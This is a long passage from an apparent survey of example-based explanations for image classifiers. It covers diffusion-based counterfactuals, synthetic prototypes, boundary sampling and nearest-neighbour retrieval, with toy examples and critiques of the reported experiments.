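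A user study tested whether people could recognise the properties. Participants watched two animations of one coordinate changing in different pictures, then chose which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. When an earlier method chose the coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 65% to 91% of the time.

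Other participants described each change in up to four words. Everyone who saw the top coordinate for perceived age used the word "glasses", and for all but one coordinate the descriptions shared a word. These results show that people can see and name what changes, but the study did not test whether they could then predict the classifier's answers.

The weakness of this approach is that every new classifier requires a new generator, and training a GAN is slow and takes careful design. Researchers have since turned to generators that they can train once and use with many classifiers.

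### Steering a diffusion model

*MaskDiME* (2026) reports that diffusion models have become the dominant generators for visual counterfactuals. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced the first method to use one, DiME, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) as an improvement on latent search. Latent search compresses a photograph into a short code, which loses unusual details that the decoder cannot restore. A diffusion model can instead start from the photograph itself, with noise added.

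The amount of noise depends on a number α_t, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x is the clean image, ε is random noise and z_t is the noisy result. At α_t = 0.64, each pixel keeps 80% of its value and receives noise of strength 0.6. To remove the noise, a network uses z_t to estimate the average μ and the spread Σ of the slightly cleaner images that could have led to it. The program draws one of these images at random and repeats the process until no noise is left. DiME adds noise only up to level 60 out of 200, so the coarse layout of the photograph survives while the details can change.

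Left alone, the model would fill in any realistic details. Steering it towards a class means shifting the average a little at each step:

z_(t−1) = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · gradient of the loss + fresh noise

The loss is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability or when the image differs too much from the query.

The classifier being explained learned from clean photographs, so its predictions and gradients are unreliable on the noisy images that appear midway through generation. The original method for steering diffusion models avoided this by training a separate classifier on noisy images. That works for generating pictures of dogs, but it doesn't explain the first classifier, because a different classifier steers the generation.

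DiME solves the problem by cleaning the image before every use of the classifier. At each noise level, it

1. runs the denoiser all the way down from the current noisy image, without steering, to get a clean image x_t;
2. applies the classifier to x_t and computes the gradient of the loss there;
3. divides this gradient by √α_t and uses it to steer a single denoising step of the noisy image.

If the classifier's prediction has not changed after denoising, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier term in the loss.

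Dividing by √α_t only approximates the gradient for the noisy image. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step of the inner denoising run, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead use the formula for adding noise. If the noise ε is fixed, a change of 1 in z_t corresponds to a change of 1/√α_t in the clean image. This treats the clean image as a rescaled copy of the noisy one and ignores what the denoiser does in between.

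One experiment tested how much the clean image matters by taking the gradient from different places. It used a classifier that distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces and a small random sample of photographs.

| Source of the gradient | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None (noise added and removed without steering) | 8.6% |
| The current noisy image | 19.7% |
| The original photograph, at every step | 70.0% |
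| A clean version of the current image (DiME) | 97.9% |

Even without steering, adding and removing noise changed the classifier's prediction for one face in twelve, so gradients from the noisy image contributed only about 11 percentage points. The original photograph gives a reliable gradient, but it becomes outdated as the image changes.

A variant of DiME that stopped steering the image as soon as the classifier's prediction changed succeeded 97.3% of the time, almost as often as the full method. The classifier assigned the variant's counterfactuals an average probability of 65% for the target class, compared with 92% for the full method. The full method therefore moves the image well past the decision boundary, which suits someone who wants a clearly visible change.

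This cleaning takes a lot of computation. Sixty steered steps, each with its own inner run of up to sixty steps, add up to about 1,800 uses of the diffusion network for one explanation. It also slightly changes the shapes of small or unusual objects, such as hands and pendants. The settings don't carry over to new data either. With its default values, DiME changed the classifier's answer for only 41% of a set of higher-resolution faces. Increasing the weight on the loss raised this to 97%, but the highest rate on traffic photographs was 90.5%.

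Later methods avoid the inner denoising run that DiME performs at each step. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) computes its guidance from the denoised image already available at each step. *MaskDiME* also works in a single pass and confines the changes to part of the image. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of steps, while DiME's grows quadratically.

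### Filtering out adversarial directions

Even on a clean photograph, a classifier's gradient still points largely towards the invisible changes that make adversarial examples. DiME relies on the remaining denoising steps to remove these changes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) adds a second classifier, trained to withstand adversarial changes, and uses it to keep the first one's gradient pointed at meaningful features. This makes the images more convincing, but the explanation then depends partly on a classifier other than the one being explained.

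DiME's inventors found a way to do without the second classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, describe ACE, which carries out an ordinary adversarial attack but puts a diffusion model between the image and the classifier. The diffusion model acts as a filter F. It adds a little noise to the image and removes it again, which wipes out fine patterns and leaves the objects in place. ACE then changes the pixels of x′ to minimise

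L_class(F(x′); target class) + λ · d(x′, x)

The classifier receives only the filtered image F(x′), so it never processes a noisy image. The gradient runs from the classifier back through the filter to the pixels of x′. A change that the filter would erase cannot affect the loss, so the gradient gives it no weight. The attack therefore has to use changes that survive the filter, and these tend to be visible to a person.

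In the toy example, suppose that the filter moves every point to the nearest point on the data line, so that both measurements become (x1 + x2)/2. After the filter, the score is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 4, and its gradient is (2, 2) instead of (1, 3). An attack that starts at the query and follows the filtered gradient reaches the boundary at (1, 1), the realistic counterfactual. A perfect filter therefore hides the classifier's greater reliance on brightness, just as requiring the counterfactual to lie on the manifold does.

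Real filters are far from perfect, and ACE's has to be weak because passing a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. On faces, ACE therefore adds noise only up to level 5 of 50 and passes the gradient through five steps. Stronger noise would filter more strictly but would also change more of the picture.

A second stage undoes unnecessary changes. For example, the filter might alter someone's hairstyle while the attack changes the smile. ACE marks the areas where the new image differs most from the query, then runs the denoiser again, restoring the original photograph outside these areas at every step. The finished counterfactual therefore differs from the query only within the marked areas. In each test, at least 95% of ACE's counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer.

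Some of the changes remain hard to see. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to a hair-colour classifier. In the portraits they show, DiME and ACE both flip the classifier's answer with faint, low-contrast changes. A filter that lets through the details of a face will also let through some patterns that only the classifier responds to.

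Later papers still use the idea of the filter. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) adapts it to networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial noise from an attack.

### Editing an embedding

Recent methods try to avoid using the classifier's gradient. *LeapFactual*, by Cao and colleagues, uses flow matching, which trains a network to carry random noise smoothly to realistic codes and back. The method moves the query's code towards noise under its current class, which removes the information about the class, and then returns it under the target class. The network trains on the classifier's predictions but doesn't need its gradient, so a human annotator could replace the classifier. Mirror-CFE, also from 2025, starts from the classifier's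 features and learns to turn altered features back into an image.

DiDAE, a method proposed by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, edits embeddings from a foundation model, a large network trained on so many images that its embeddings are useful for many tasks. Their experiments mainly use CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. DiDAE leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a diffusion model to turn its embeddings back into images. The edits follow a dictionary of directions in the embedding space, each of which ideally corresponds to one visible property.

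The directions can come from labelled images, from the main ways in which the embeddings vary, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Whatever their source, an embedding z has a coefficient c_k that gives the amount of direction v_k in it. To change this amount to c′_k, DiDAE computes

z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k

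Producing a counterfactual then takes four steps:

1. Compute the query's embedding, and find the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce the query exactly.
2. Choose a direction. To find out which way to move along it, consult a linear copy of the classifier, fitted beforehand to predict the classifier's scores from the embeddings.
3. Move the coefficient to the lowest or highest value that occurs in a set of real images.
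4. Run the diffusion model from the saved noise with the edited embedding.

Reusing the noise preserves the pose, layout and texture, which the embedding does not fully determine. The program repeats steps two to four for each direction, so one photograph yields a series of counterfactuals, each with a different property changed.

In the toy example, let the embedding be the point itself, with shape and brightness as the two directions. In the training points, shape ranges from 0.5 to 2.3 and brightness from 0.6 to 2.2. Lowering the query's shape to 0.5 gives the point (0.5, 2), whose score is 2.5, so the classifier still outputs A. Lowering its brightness to 0.6 gives (2, 0.6), whose score is −0.2, so the output changes to B. The two edits show that the classifier depends more on the background than on the object. Neither latent search nor a perfect filter could have produced these points,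 because they lie off the data line.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each coefficient to its usual range does not guarantee a realistic combination. Combining coefficients freely within those ranges makes it possible to expose a shortcut, but it also requires the decoder to generate combinations that may not have appeared in its training data.

DiDAE is fast because it computes no gradients and runs no search for each image. Its inventors say it is up to 2,000 times faster than the state of the art, by which they mean the smooth counterfactual explorer, a gradient-based method from the same group. The speedup depends heavily on the data. On one graphics processor, DiDAE produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second for synthetic images of squares, about 2,400 times as many as the older method. It produced 14.3 per second for portraits, roughly 700 times as many, and 0.35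 per second for microscope images of tissue, only 17 times as many. DiDAE also needs an existing decoder and dictionary, although one can download both for everyday photographs.

**Finding shortcuts.** DiDAE is fast enough to search a whole dictionary for the directions that a classifier uses. It first fits a linear copy of the classifier that relies on as few directions as possible, which leaves a short list of candidates. For each candidate and each photograph, it checks whether the edit would change the linear copy's answer. If so, it generates the edited image and gives it to the real classifier. The edit counts as a flip only if the real classifier's answer changes and the new image, when embedded again, has moved along the intended direction.

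These checks change the results considerably. Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted a shortcut by selecting training photographs so that jets of water helped distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. The direction for water jets flipped the linear copy 444 times, and 92 of these flips passed both checks, which put it first in the ranking. Another direction flipped the linear copy 309 times, the second-highest number, but only four of those flips passed.

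**Freight cars and railway tracks.** The classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars had no planted shortcut. It was a single linear layer on top of DINOv3, trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. DINOv3 is a different foundation model from the one that supplied the dictionary. People usually explore a dictionary by looking at the directions that are strongest in the photographs. Here that method found a direction for trains, which doesn't help tell the two kinds of railway car apart.

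DiDAE's top-ranked direction changed the body of the freight car, which is legitimate evidence. Railway tracks ranked second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti ranked third. Other researchers had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but not railway tracks.

The generated images also showed that the direction's automatically assigned label, "tracks", was imprecise. Adding the direction produced a view along a track running into the distance, rather than just adding rails to the picture. Often the view contained no car, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car.

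To repair the classifier, the researchers collected counterfactuals in which only the shortcut had changed, gave them the original photographs' labels and added them to the training data. The first author decided which directions were shortcuts. After one round, the average accuracy over four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

This is thin evidence for the repair. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. In an average over four groups, one of those 28 photographs counts for 0.9 of a percentage point, so the improvement may amount to about one photograph. The fireboat results are better evidence because the shortcut was known in advance. Average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, and most of the gain came from images without a water jet, where a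 classifier that relies on the jet would probably fail.

The discovery of the tracks is better supported than the repair, because the real classifier changed its answer in each of the 40 verified cases. It is less certain what the classifier responded to. Bender, Kunz and colleagues report that the edits often rearranged the whole scene, changing the camera angle and sometimes removing the car itself along with the passenger-car label. They suspect that photographs of railway cars, unlike portraits, fall into many separate clusters, and that the decoder has to jump between clusters to change the class, but they have not tested this.

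## Synthetic prototypes and samples from the boundary

A counterfactual explains one classification. Prototypes and boundary samples don't require a particular input to explain, so they suit someone who wants to know how a classifier behaves in general. A prototype shows what a typical pug or handwritten 7 looks like according to the classifier, and a program finds one by searching for an input that scores high for that class. The program can also search for boundary samples, which are inputs where the scores for different classes are tied.

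### Maximising a class score

The usual way to synthesise a prototype is activation maximisation. The program starts from a random image, computes the gradient of the class's score, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The same procedure works for any neuron in the network. Researchers call the resulting images feature visualisations.

Without further restrictions, the search ends at images that activate the network strongly but resemble nothing recognizable. In the toy example, a search from (0, 0) along the gradient (1, 3) soon reaches (1, 3). The score there is 6, but the background is brighter than in any training point and the shape is unremarkable. Early remedies were hand-written rules, such as blurring the image between steps.

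Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these rules with a generator G. Their program changes the generator's code z to

maximise s(G(z)) − λ · ‖z‖

where s is the class's score before the softmax. The penalty is small (λ = 0.005), so they also limited each number in the code to a range based on the values it takes for real images. The toy example shows why the limit matters. On the data line the score is 4t − 4, which grows without end as t increases, and so small a penalty never stops it. If t may range from 0 to 3, the search ends at the limit and returns the prototype (3, 3), with a score of 8.

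One could instead search a collection for the real images with the highest scores, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that this leaves it unclear which part of an image matters. The grass in a photograph of a lawn mower may or may not have contributed to a high score for "lawn mower". If an image synthesised from scratch for that class also contains grass, the network is more likely to have learned to rely on it.

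But the generator could have added the grass, since it learned from photographs in which lawn mowers stand on lawns. To find out how much the generator contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered images into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then synthesised prototypes with the same generator as before, which had never learned to produce such pictures. The prototypes of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, while those of the ordinary classes mostly looked normal. This shows that the classifier also influences coarse properties of the prototypes, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier or the generator is responsible for something as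 specific as grass under a lawn mower.

### Why the highest score need not be typical

The two training points in class A of the toy data average (1.8, 1.8), which has a score of 3.2 and a probability of 96%. The synthetic prototype (3, 3) has a probability of 99.97%, but it lies well beyond every training point. Maximising a score exaggerates whatever raises it. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was. They chose the settings of their search by looking at the results.

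A single image also represents a varied class badly. For some classes, the method produced blobs of fur or part of a bus at the edge of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 2% of the school bus images in the training data showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% of the images of table lamps, which the method drew well. They moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes and trained another network. The prototypes for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. The odd pictures therefore reflected what the network had learned from a varied class.

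A high score for a class also doesn't necessarily distinguish it from similar classes. The prototypes for Indian and African elephants were almost impossible to tell apart, because most of what raises one score also raises the other. The probability after the softmax depends on how far a class's score exceeds the others. When the search maximised this probability instead, preliminary results showed distinct patterns for the two elephants, although the patterns were hard to interpret.

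Choosing prototypes from real data avoids the exaggeration. In 2016, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method that selects a few real examples whose distribution matches that of the whole collection as closely as possible. It then adds "criticisms", real examples from the regions the prototypes represent worst. For the school buses, the prototypes would probably be close-ups and partial views, and a photograph of a whole bus could appear among the criticisms. A viewer who sees both is less likely to assume that every member of the class resembles the prototypes. But such a selection summarises the data, and it provides information about the classifier only if the method groups images by the classifier's answers or measures their similarity by the classifier's embeddings.

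### Images that bypass normal processing

A more serious objection to synthetic prototypes is that a network may process them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations depict anything. They took one existing unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from synthetic visualisations. They then connected all three to a new unit, so that the detector lets through the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for everything else. The new unit responds to feathers in natural images, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut.

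The detector can easily tell visualisations from photographs, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time. With such circuits, Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualisations of every class in Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no detector. Visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the method adds units that stay inactive below that level. In another network, this gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy.

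Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few people would tamper with a network in this way, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured the correlation between the two sets of activations in every layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to the cat visualisation, and rose only in the last third.

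Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. If they guess the midpoint of those two values for any other input, they will be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error. The information is also not enough to tell whether an input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

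For example, we can compare the toy classifier's score with that of a second classifier with the weights swapped, where both measurements range from 0 to 3.

| Input | x1 + 3·x2 − 4 (relies on background) | 3·x1 + x2 − 4 (relies on shape) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the maximum | 8 | 8 |
| (0, 0), the minimum | −4 | −4 |
| (0, 3) | 5, class A | −1, class B |
| (3, 0) | −1, class B | 5, class A |

The two have the same prototype for each class, with the same scores, so the prototypes cannot reveal which classifier relies on the shortcut.

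Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise showing real images alongside, although others have found ways to manipulate a network's real examples too. The experiment with cut-up and recoloured images partly answers their criticism, because its prototypes did change with what the network had learned, even if the network processes them unusually. Another possible reply is that the layer-by-layer test used images optimised without a trained generator. Images from a good generator look more like photographs and might activate more of the same units, but that would have to be measured.

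The mathematical argument applies to any method that returns only the extremes of a score, with or without a generator. It applies less to counterfactuals and boundary samples, because they support a more modest claim about the classifier's answer for the image shown. The classifier has processed that exact image, so its answer is a fact. Tampering is still a threat, since a hidden detector could treat all generated images differently from photographs. The layer-by-layer comparison is also worth running on any generated example before using it to draw conclusions about photographs.

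### Sampling at a chosen confidence

*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) generates realistic inputs for which the classifier has a chosen confidence. For a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread, the target might be 50% corgi and 50% bread, which gives boundary samples, or 100% corgi, which gives something closer to prototypes. The method draws many such images at random, in proportion to how likely each one is under the generator, whereas activation maximisation looks for a single best image.

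The inputs that match the target exactly form a level set, and sampling from it directly does not work. On the toy data line, a tie occurs only at t = 1, and the chance of drawing exactly that number from a continuous range is zero. A search also has nothing to guide it, because every input off the level set is equally unacceptable.

Booth and colleagues therefore relax the target. They act as if someone had read the classifier's probability q from an instrument with a small random error, and the reading had come out at the target q*. A code z then receives the weight

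(likelihood of z under the generator) · exp(−(q(G(z)) − q*)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the size of the error, which they set to 0.05. As σ shrinks towards 0, the samples approach the exact level set. In the toy example, with a target of 50%, the exponential factor is 1 at t = 1 and 0.61 at t = 1.05, where the probability of A is 55%. At the query, t = 2, it is less than 10 to the power of −20. Ties between two of many classes need two such factors. The first pulls the gap between the two classes' probabilities towards 0. The second pulls the lead of the weaker one over every other class towards 0.5.

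The sampling itself is a Markov chain, a random walk through the latent space that visits codes in proportion to their weight. Its simplest version repeats three steps:

1. Change the current code slightly at random.
2. Decode the new code into an image, run the classifier on it and compute the new weight.
3. Move to the new code if its weight is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights, and otherwise stay.

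For example, a proposed move from t = 1.05 to t = 1.1 has about a 23% chance of being accepted if both codes are equally likely under the generator. This version needs only the classifier's probabilities. When gradients are available, Booth and colleagues use a faster variant that follows them. Each step took one to four seconds on a single graphics processor, and they ran 500 to 2,000 steps for most of their experiments.

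The method found many ties that did not appear in the test data. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it produced ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, but failed for pairs as different as 0 and 7. Among 10,000 test images, only 12 had probabilities between 40% and 60% for two classes, and these covered ten pairs. For small pictures of clothes, the method covered 28 pairs and the test images covered 12.

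Booth and colleagues also searched for confident mistakes. They trained a generator on data from which they had removed one class, then searched for images that the classifier would assign to that class with near certainty, so every image they found had to be misclassified. Some mistakes were understandable, such as thin 8s labelled as 1s. But the classifier also labelled chunky shoes as bags. The test set would not have revealed this, because it contained no ankle boots misclassified as bags, and the one sneaker that seemed to be misclassified that way was actually a bag with the wrong label.

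In another case, the classifier was 97.1% certain that a computer-rendered scene of cubes and cylinders contained a sphere. A map of influential pixels highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers rendered the scene again without it, the probability of a sphere dropped to 0.1%. The second image makes the explanation convincing because it tests the suspected cause.

The successful searches used a variational autoencoder. With GANs, whose images were sharper and more realistic, the search found no ambiguous digits or clothes. Booth and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which they think is confident about every sharp image. In support of this, sampling with a GAN succeeded when they deliberately trained a classifier to be unsure. If they are right, some of the ties found with the autoencoder may be due as much to its blurred images as to any real resemblance between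 the classes. In general, a search could fail because the classifier is never undecided about realistic inputs, because the generator cannot produce the inputs that leave it undecided, or because the random walk stopped too early.

### Grouping the samples

A few thousand boundary samples are too many to look at. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to a handful of borderline prototypes, each typical of one group of boundary samples rather than of a class. The images come from GASTeN, a GAN that Luís Cunha and colleagues introduced in 2023 for testing two-class classifiers. GASTeN first trains as an ordinary GAN to learn to make realistic images. Its loss then gains a term that grows as the classifier's probability moves away from 50%, which pushes the generator to make images near the boundary. Bayes-TrEx searches the codes of an existing generator,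 whereas GASTeN needs a newly trained generator for each classifier but can then produce samples without a search.

Gomes and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Generate 15,000 images with GASTeN.
2. Keep those whose probability is within 0.1 of a tie, that is, between 40% and 60%.
3. Take their embeddings from the classifier's last hidden layer, compress these to fewer dimensions and divide them into clusters.
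4. From each cluster, pick the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to all the others.

Gomes and colleagues applied this method to 15 classifiers, three small networks for each of five pairs of similar classes, such as 7 and 1 or sneakers and sandals. They describe one case in detail, a classifier that distinguished 7s from 1s and had the best-separated clusters. Its prototypes showed the digit at different rotations, but all of them lacked part of the 7's upper section. A map of each pixel's influence showed that the top corner and the middle line counted towards 7. They conclude that the network had trouble learning the missing part.

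Their evidence for this is limited. A 7 without its top looks like a 1 to people as well, so the network may have learned the digit correctly. The generator was also inefficient. GASTeN had trained it to produce ties, but the filter discarded 86% of its images on average. The rest scored about 250 points worse on the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones. Part of that increase is expected, because most real digits are clear and a set of ambiguous ones would differ from them even if people had written them all. But Gomes and colleagues also suspect noise in the images, and they call the clustering quality modest. They judged the prototypes by eye and did not test whether the prototypes helped anyone predict the classifier's answers.

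### Ambiguous images and clear images without a clear answer

A classifier can assign a probability of 50% because an object is borderline or because the classifier relies on a shortcut. In the toy example, the points (1, 1) and (2.2, 0.6) both have a score of 0. Suppose again that the true members of class A are the objects with a shape value above 1. The first point is then borderline, so a tie is sensible. The second is plainly an A in front of a dark background, and the classifier is undecided only because it relies on the background. A sampler that follows the data closely returns the first point and misses the second, which is the one that would expose the shortcut.

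Real generators produce both kinds. Booth and colleagues found ties where the image between 3 and 7 was clearly a 7, and the one between a bag and a coat was clearly a bag. You can't tell from the probability alone which kind an image is, so someone has to ask people.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate about 20,000 images of digits on which one network was tied or two networks confidently disagreed. To exclude scribbles, they filtered the images with another network, trained on people's judgements of whether an image was a digit at all. Then 246 people said which digit they saw. Their answers were nearly unanimous for about half of the images, so many of the images on which the networks tied or disagreed were clear to people.

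How often people were divided depended on the pair of digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 succeeded, but fewer than 3% of those between 7 and 8 did. For one of the networks, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The 0.08 figure probably understates the usual agreement, because the images were chosen for being hard for networks, which excluded the easy ones that everyone agrees on. Even so, it means that among boundary samples a network's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether people would disagree.

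The images that are hard to classify also differ between networks. Vlaar (2021), in *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, used a GAN to make images that change gradually from one digit into another, and had both volunteers and networks classify them. Networks with the same accuracy on the standard test behaved differently on these images. A boundary sample therefore describes one trained network, and may be easy for another with the same test accuracy. Vlaar also found that, on images people found difficult, the predictions of more accurate networks varied less from run to run. This is not obviously an improvement, because a network that gives the same answer every time for an image that could be either of two digits may be overconfident.

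How to handle a boundary sample depends on whether people agree about what it shows. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a good classifier should decline to answer on its borderline prototypes, which makes sense for images that people also disagree about. Where people agree, declining would only hide the classifier's error. It is better to add the image to the training data with the label people gave it, a use that Gomes and colleagues also propose.

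## Nearest-neighbour retrieval and the space in which neighbours are near

Retrieving real examples requires only a collection, usually the training data, and a measure of distance. A search can return the closest example from the query's own class (the nearest like neighbour) and the closest from another class (the nearest unlike neighbour). The results depend on what the distance measures and on whether the classes come from the dataset's labels or the classifier's predictions.

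### Labels and predictions

Every training example has an assigned label and a class that the classifier predicts for it. An explanation of the classifier should use the predicted class to decide which neighbours are like and which are unlike. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" that the classifier classifies as a dog lies on the dog side of the decision boundary. Poché and colleagues warn that retrieval methods don't always check the predicted class, and that a supposedly similar example with a different prediction confuses the user.

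The labels are still worth showing, because a disagreement between label and prediction can reveal an error. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a network that classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images also looked like cursive 6s but were labelled 0, so the mistake may have come from the data.

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for labelling errors in the test data by looking for images whose neighbours strongly supported a class other than the image's own label. Some of the labels were plainly wrong, such as a 4 labelled as a 9, and others were debatable, such as the label of a 5 that the writer had apparently corrected into a 0.

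### How the space changes the neighbour

Suppose the toy collection contains three more objects, and we want the one nearest to the query (2, 2). We could compute distance from the measurements themselves, from each measurement's contribution to the score (its value times its weight, so 2 and 6 for the query), or from the final score alone.

| Object | Distance between measurements | Distance between contributions | Difference in score |
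|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.4) | **0.40** | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| (2.6, 2) | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 2.5) | 1.58 | 2.12 | **0** |

Each distance gives a different nearest neighbour. The first does not depend on the classifier. The second weights a change in brightness three times as heavily as a change in shape, as the classifier does. The third treats objects as identical if they have the same classifier score, even if they get it for different reasons. The nearest neighbour under this third distance, (0.5, 2.5), has the shape of a B and a bright background. Showing this object with its true label would reveal the shortcut, but with the classifier's label, A, it appears to confirm the prediction.

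Measuring the distance between photographs by their pixels favours images with similar colours and layout, and gives the same neighbours for any classifier. A network's final outputs, by contrast, retain almost nothing except the predicted class. Schneider (2023) explains in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* that a large enough network classifies its training images almost perfectly, so its final outputs are nearly the same for all members of a class. Neighbours found by comparing these outputs tend to support the network's answer whether it is right or wrong.

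A third option is to find neighbours using the embeddings of a separate network such as CLIP. These neighbours may look convincingly similar, but they reflect similarity in CLIP's embedding space, so replacing the classifier would leave them unchanged. They provide evidence about the classifier only if someone runs it on them and compares its predictions.

### Comparing neighbours layer by layer

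Papernot and McDaniel avoid choosing one layer by searching all of them. Their method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, uses an already trained network and works as follows:

1. Run the query through the network and record its embedding at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the closest embeddings and note their labels. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each possible class, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
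4. Make the same count for a set of held-out images, using their correct labels. The support for a class is the share of held-out images whose count is at least as high as the query's.
5. Answer with the class that has the most support. This support is the answer's credibility.

For example, a network with four layers yields 300 neighbours. If 280 of them are labelled 7 and 20 are labelled 1, the count against 7 is 20. If 600 of 750 held-out images have a count of 20 or more, the answer 7 has a credibility of 80%.

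On three collections of digits and traffic signs, the method was about as accurate as the network alone. It was much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When a digit classifier received pictures of letters, the method's average credibility was 6%, while the network's average probability for its answer was 33%.

Comparing neighbours across layers also shows where an answer goes wrong. For adversarial images, the neighbours at early layers often still come from the original class, while the wrong class predominates at later layers. But an attacker can target the neighbours as well. Papernot and McDaniel changed the method's answer for 70% of a set of house-number images by making each image's first-layer embedding resemble that of another class. They note that the altered digits often looked ambiguous or like the wrong digit to people too.

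The researchers also used neighbours to examine a suspected racial bias. A well-known network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten training images in that class nearest to the photograph in the last hidden layer showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. After they cropped out the football, the network classified the photograph as "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white like Obama.

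Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the ball contributed to the first answer, perhaps along with skin colour. The neighbours alone are weak evidence that the ball mattered, because the search covered only basketball pictures, in which balls are common. The crop is better evidence, since the answer changed when the ball disappeared, but it doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour, which was the same in both versions.

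### Twin systems

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, call a network paired with a case-retrieval system "twin systems". The retrieval system uses the same data as the network and needs some description of what the network relies on, so that it can measure distance accordingly.

An early method, from the South Korean group, weighted each feature in the distance by its sensitivity, which is how much the network's predictions change, on average over the training data, when that feature is set to zero. This gives every query the same weights, although a feature may matter for some queries and not for others. The Dublin group instead made many small random changes to the query, fitted a linear model to the network's resulting predictions, and used that model's weights in the distance.

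Kenny and Keane's method, COLE, finds neighbours by comparing contributions, like the second distance in the toy table. For an image network, *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* describes a contribution as a neuron's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the predicted class. A very active neuron with no connection to that class therefore doesn't affect the distance. The same neuron would count as much as any other in Papernot and McDaniel's search, which compares activations.

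Kenny and Keane tested the methods by measuring how often the twin's prediction, based on the neighbours it retrieved, matched the network's. COLE performed best. However, two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. In the toy example, retrieval by score would agree with the classifier almost perfectly, yet it treats a B-shaped object on a bright background as the query's closest match. Poché and colleagues also warn that methods for computing contributions may not capture how a network really works, which would affect any neighbours found with them.

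Even with a suitable distance, people may not see why a neighbour is near. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where the person notices the colour but the model uses the shape. Keane and Kenny therefore add that, for twins to work, the neighbours must have a simple enough relationship to the query and the user must know the subject well enough to recognise it.

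### Nearly equal distances and hubs

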